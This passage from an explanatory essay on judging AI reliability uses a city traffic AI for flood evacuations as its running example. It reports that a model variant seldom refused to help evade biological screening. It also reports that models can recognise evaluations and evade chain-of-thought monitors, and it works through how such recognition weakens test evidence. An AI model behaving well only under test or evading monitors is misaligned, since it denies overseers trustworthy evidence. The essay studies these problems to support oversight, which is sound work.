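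Suppose the city's logs show that an exit road was completely full in 50 of the 20,000 rush hours, usually because of an accident. These were the rush hours most like an evacuation, and in 25 of them a control-room operator had to change the signals by hand before the junction locked up. The AI therefore did not achieve its clean record alone. In an evacuation, exit roads could fill in all twenty districts within the same half-hour, and the operators could not attend to them all.

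The operators may have stepped in when they did not need to. To find out, engineers can replay the 25 cases in the simulator without the operator. If 20 of them end in a blocked junction, the AI fails in 20 of 50 cases, or 40%, when an exit road is full. This rate is more relevant to an evacuation than 1.5 in 10,000.

The calculation requires both the number of near misses and the number of times the situation arose. Pan and colleagues point out that public incident reports about AI rarely include the second number, so readers usually can't calculate rates from them. The city also needs to know what caused each near miss. If all 25 had come from snow on the sensors, they would be of little use for predicting how the system would perform in an evacuation during a summer flood.

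### Updates can make a record obsolete

Unlike a bridge, an AI system may change several times in a year while keeping the same name. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration in use, so developers should document any change to the model, its instructions or its tools and retest whatever the change could affect.

If the city's supplier last updated the traffic AI three months ago, the present version has run for only about 2,500 of the 20,000 rush hours. Those 2,500 show only that serious faults occur in at most about 1.2 in 1,000 rush hours, a limit eight times as high as the one from the full record. The older rush hours are still some evidence if the update was small. Engineers can feed the same recorded traffic to both versions and see how often their decisions differ. Even if the two versions agree on every recorded rush hour, they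 could behave differently in an evacuation, just as models with equal scores on ordinary data can perform differently under other conditions.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly a change to a model can overturn a test result. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested the OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. With some external safeguards switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had themselves refused to help someone evade biological screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

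All this happened within three weeks, in variants of the same underlying model. A buyer would have misjudged the early variant by relying on GPT-6 Astra's record, and the updated variant by relying on the first test. Variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, so SecureBio might have missed the change if it had tested only the complete product.

### Models that recognize a test

Crash-test results are useful partly because a car cannot detect that it is being tested. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, or at least write that they think they are. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its current scenario, including whether the scenario is a test. OpenAI notes that such reasoning is not harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring or training.

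The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as summarized by the commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we should assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested. A comparison of two models cannot establish this, but it is a prudent assumption for anyone who relies on the tests.

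Transformer, a publication about AI, described the difficulty when GPT-6 Astra came out: it is hard to know whether the model is safe or just knew that someone was grading it. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognizes, and suppose it always behaves well in those. If q is its failure rate when it believes the situation is real, its failure rate in tests is

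(1 − r) × q

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate in tests is at most about 1%. If the model recognizes none of them as tests, the same limit applies to q. If it recognizes 90% of them, the limit on q rises to 10%, the same as after 30 clean tests with none recognized. If it recognizes 99%, q could be as high as 99%, so the 300 tests barely limit it.

This is a worst case, because a model may behave the same whether or not it recognizes a test. But r is hard to measure. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card to emphasize that its measurements cover only the metagaming that the model writes in its chain of thought. They miss cases where the model recognizes a test without writing so, and they are even less reliable if the model evades monitors. The measured rate may also rise because the model writes about tests more often, even if it doesn't recognize any more of them. OpenAI also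 added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Testers can make ordinary cases look real by replaying real ones, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, but they can't replay an event that has never happened. A model with information on how rarely cities evacuate may reasonably classify any evacuation it encounters as a test, however realistic the details. It might then misclassify a real evacuation, and nobody knows how it would behave in that case.

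A traffic AI that receives only car counts probably has no concept of being tested. It could still behave differently in a simulator if, for example, simulated counts are smoother than real ones. A language model might recognize a test, so if the city adds one to read police messages and coordinate the districts, the council should put less trust in simulated evacuations that go well.

### The decision about the evacuation

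The council only has to compare the AI's reliability with that of its existing plan, in which the signals switch to fixed timings and police direct traffic at the main junctions. Suppose this plan fails in 5% of simulated evacuations.

| Finding | What the council should do |
|---|---|
| 30 clean simulated evacuations | Keep the existing plan, because the AI could fail in up to 10% |
| 300 clean, independent simulated evacuations | Prefer the AI, if the simulator is faithful |
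| The 300 runs came from only ten floods | Keep the existing plan until the AI has passed more floods |
| The AI blocks junctions when exit roads are full, and the simulator had too few full roads | Reject this version, even after 300 clean runs |
| The fireworks traffic clears as predicted, and the drill confirms the simulator's timings | Give the 300 clean runs much more weight |
| The supplier updates the AI | Repeat the tests that the update could affect before using the new version |

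One failure in the 300 runs would not be decisive, because it would raise the upper limit on the AI's failure rate to only about 1.6%, still well below 5%. The cause of the failure would matter more than that number. For example, a failure that begins with flooded sensors is serious if sensors flood less often in the simulator than in reality. If the supplier repairs the fault, the AI also has to pass new evacuations, because the supplier may have tuned the repair to the one it failed.

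Comparing the AI's plan with fixed timings in the same simulator makes the result less dependent on the simulator's accuracy. If simulated drivers are too cooperative, both plans look better than they are, but the better plan may still score higher. Other errors favour one plan. For example, a simulator without sensor faults favours the AI, because fixed timings need no sensors.

### What to do without the evidence

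If the council cannot get this evidence before the flood season, it can still use the AI during rush hours and limit its role in emergencies.

The simplest limit is on the conditions of use. The AI runs the signals on ordinary days, and the fixed timings take over in an evacuation. An official evacuation order or a high river level should trigger the change, rather than the AI's own confidence, because a model may be confident in conditions it has never seen. A rule based on one measurement can still miss an emergency, such as a chemical leak when the river is low.

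The second option is to *hand over early*. Suppose police need 45 minutes to reach the main junctions, and the roads fill 30 minutes after an evacuation order. If the handover starts with the order, the police arrive 15 minutes too late, like the Spanish operators who could not reconnect their reactors in time. The police therefore have to set out before the order, while the river is still rising. But if only one flood warning in five leads to an evacuation, four out of five call-outs will be unnecessary.

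Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the decision to a person. In an evacuation, this helps only if someone is ready to make that decision, so the city has to practise the handover as well as the AI's part.

The council can also *limit the possible loss*. Pan and colleagues recommend treating an AI agent like an untrusted account, with restricted authority and independent checks that it cannot override. Many traffic signals already have such a check, called a conflict monitor, which switches a junction to flashing lights if crossing streams of traffic would both get a green light. The monitor prevents collisions whatever the AI does, but it does not prevent traffic jams.

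To limit the damage from jams, the council could leave the AI in charge of only three of the twenty districts during an evacuation. If the districts have about equal populations, a complete failure there would delay about 15% of residents. Without knowing how likely the AI is to fail, the council can still decide whether it could accept that. The 15% limit holds only if jams don't spread beyond the three districts, so these should not lie on anyone else's route out of the city. If the AI would have done better than the fixed timings, people in the other seventeen districts will take longer to leave than necessary.
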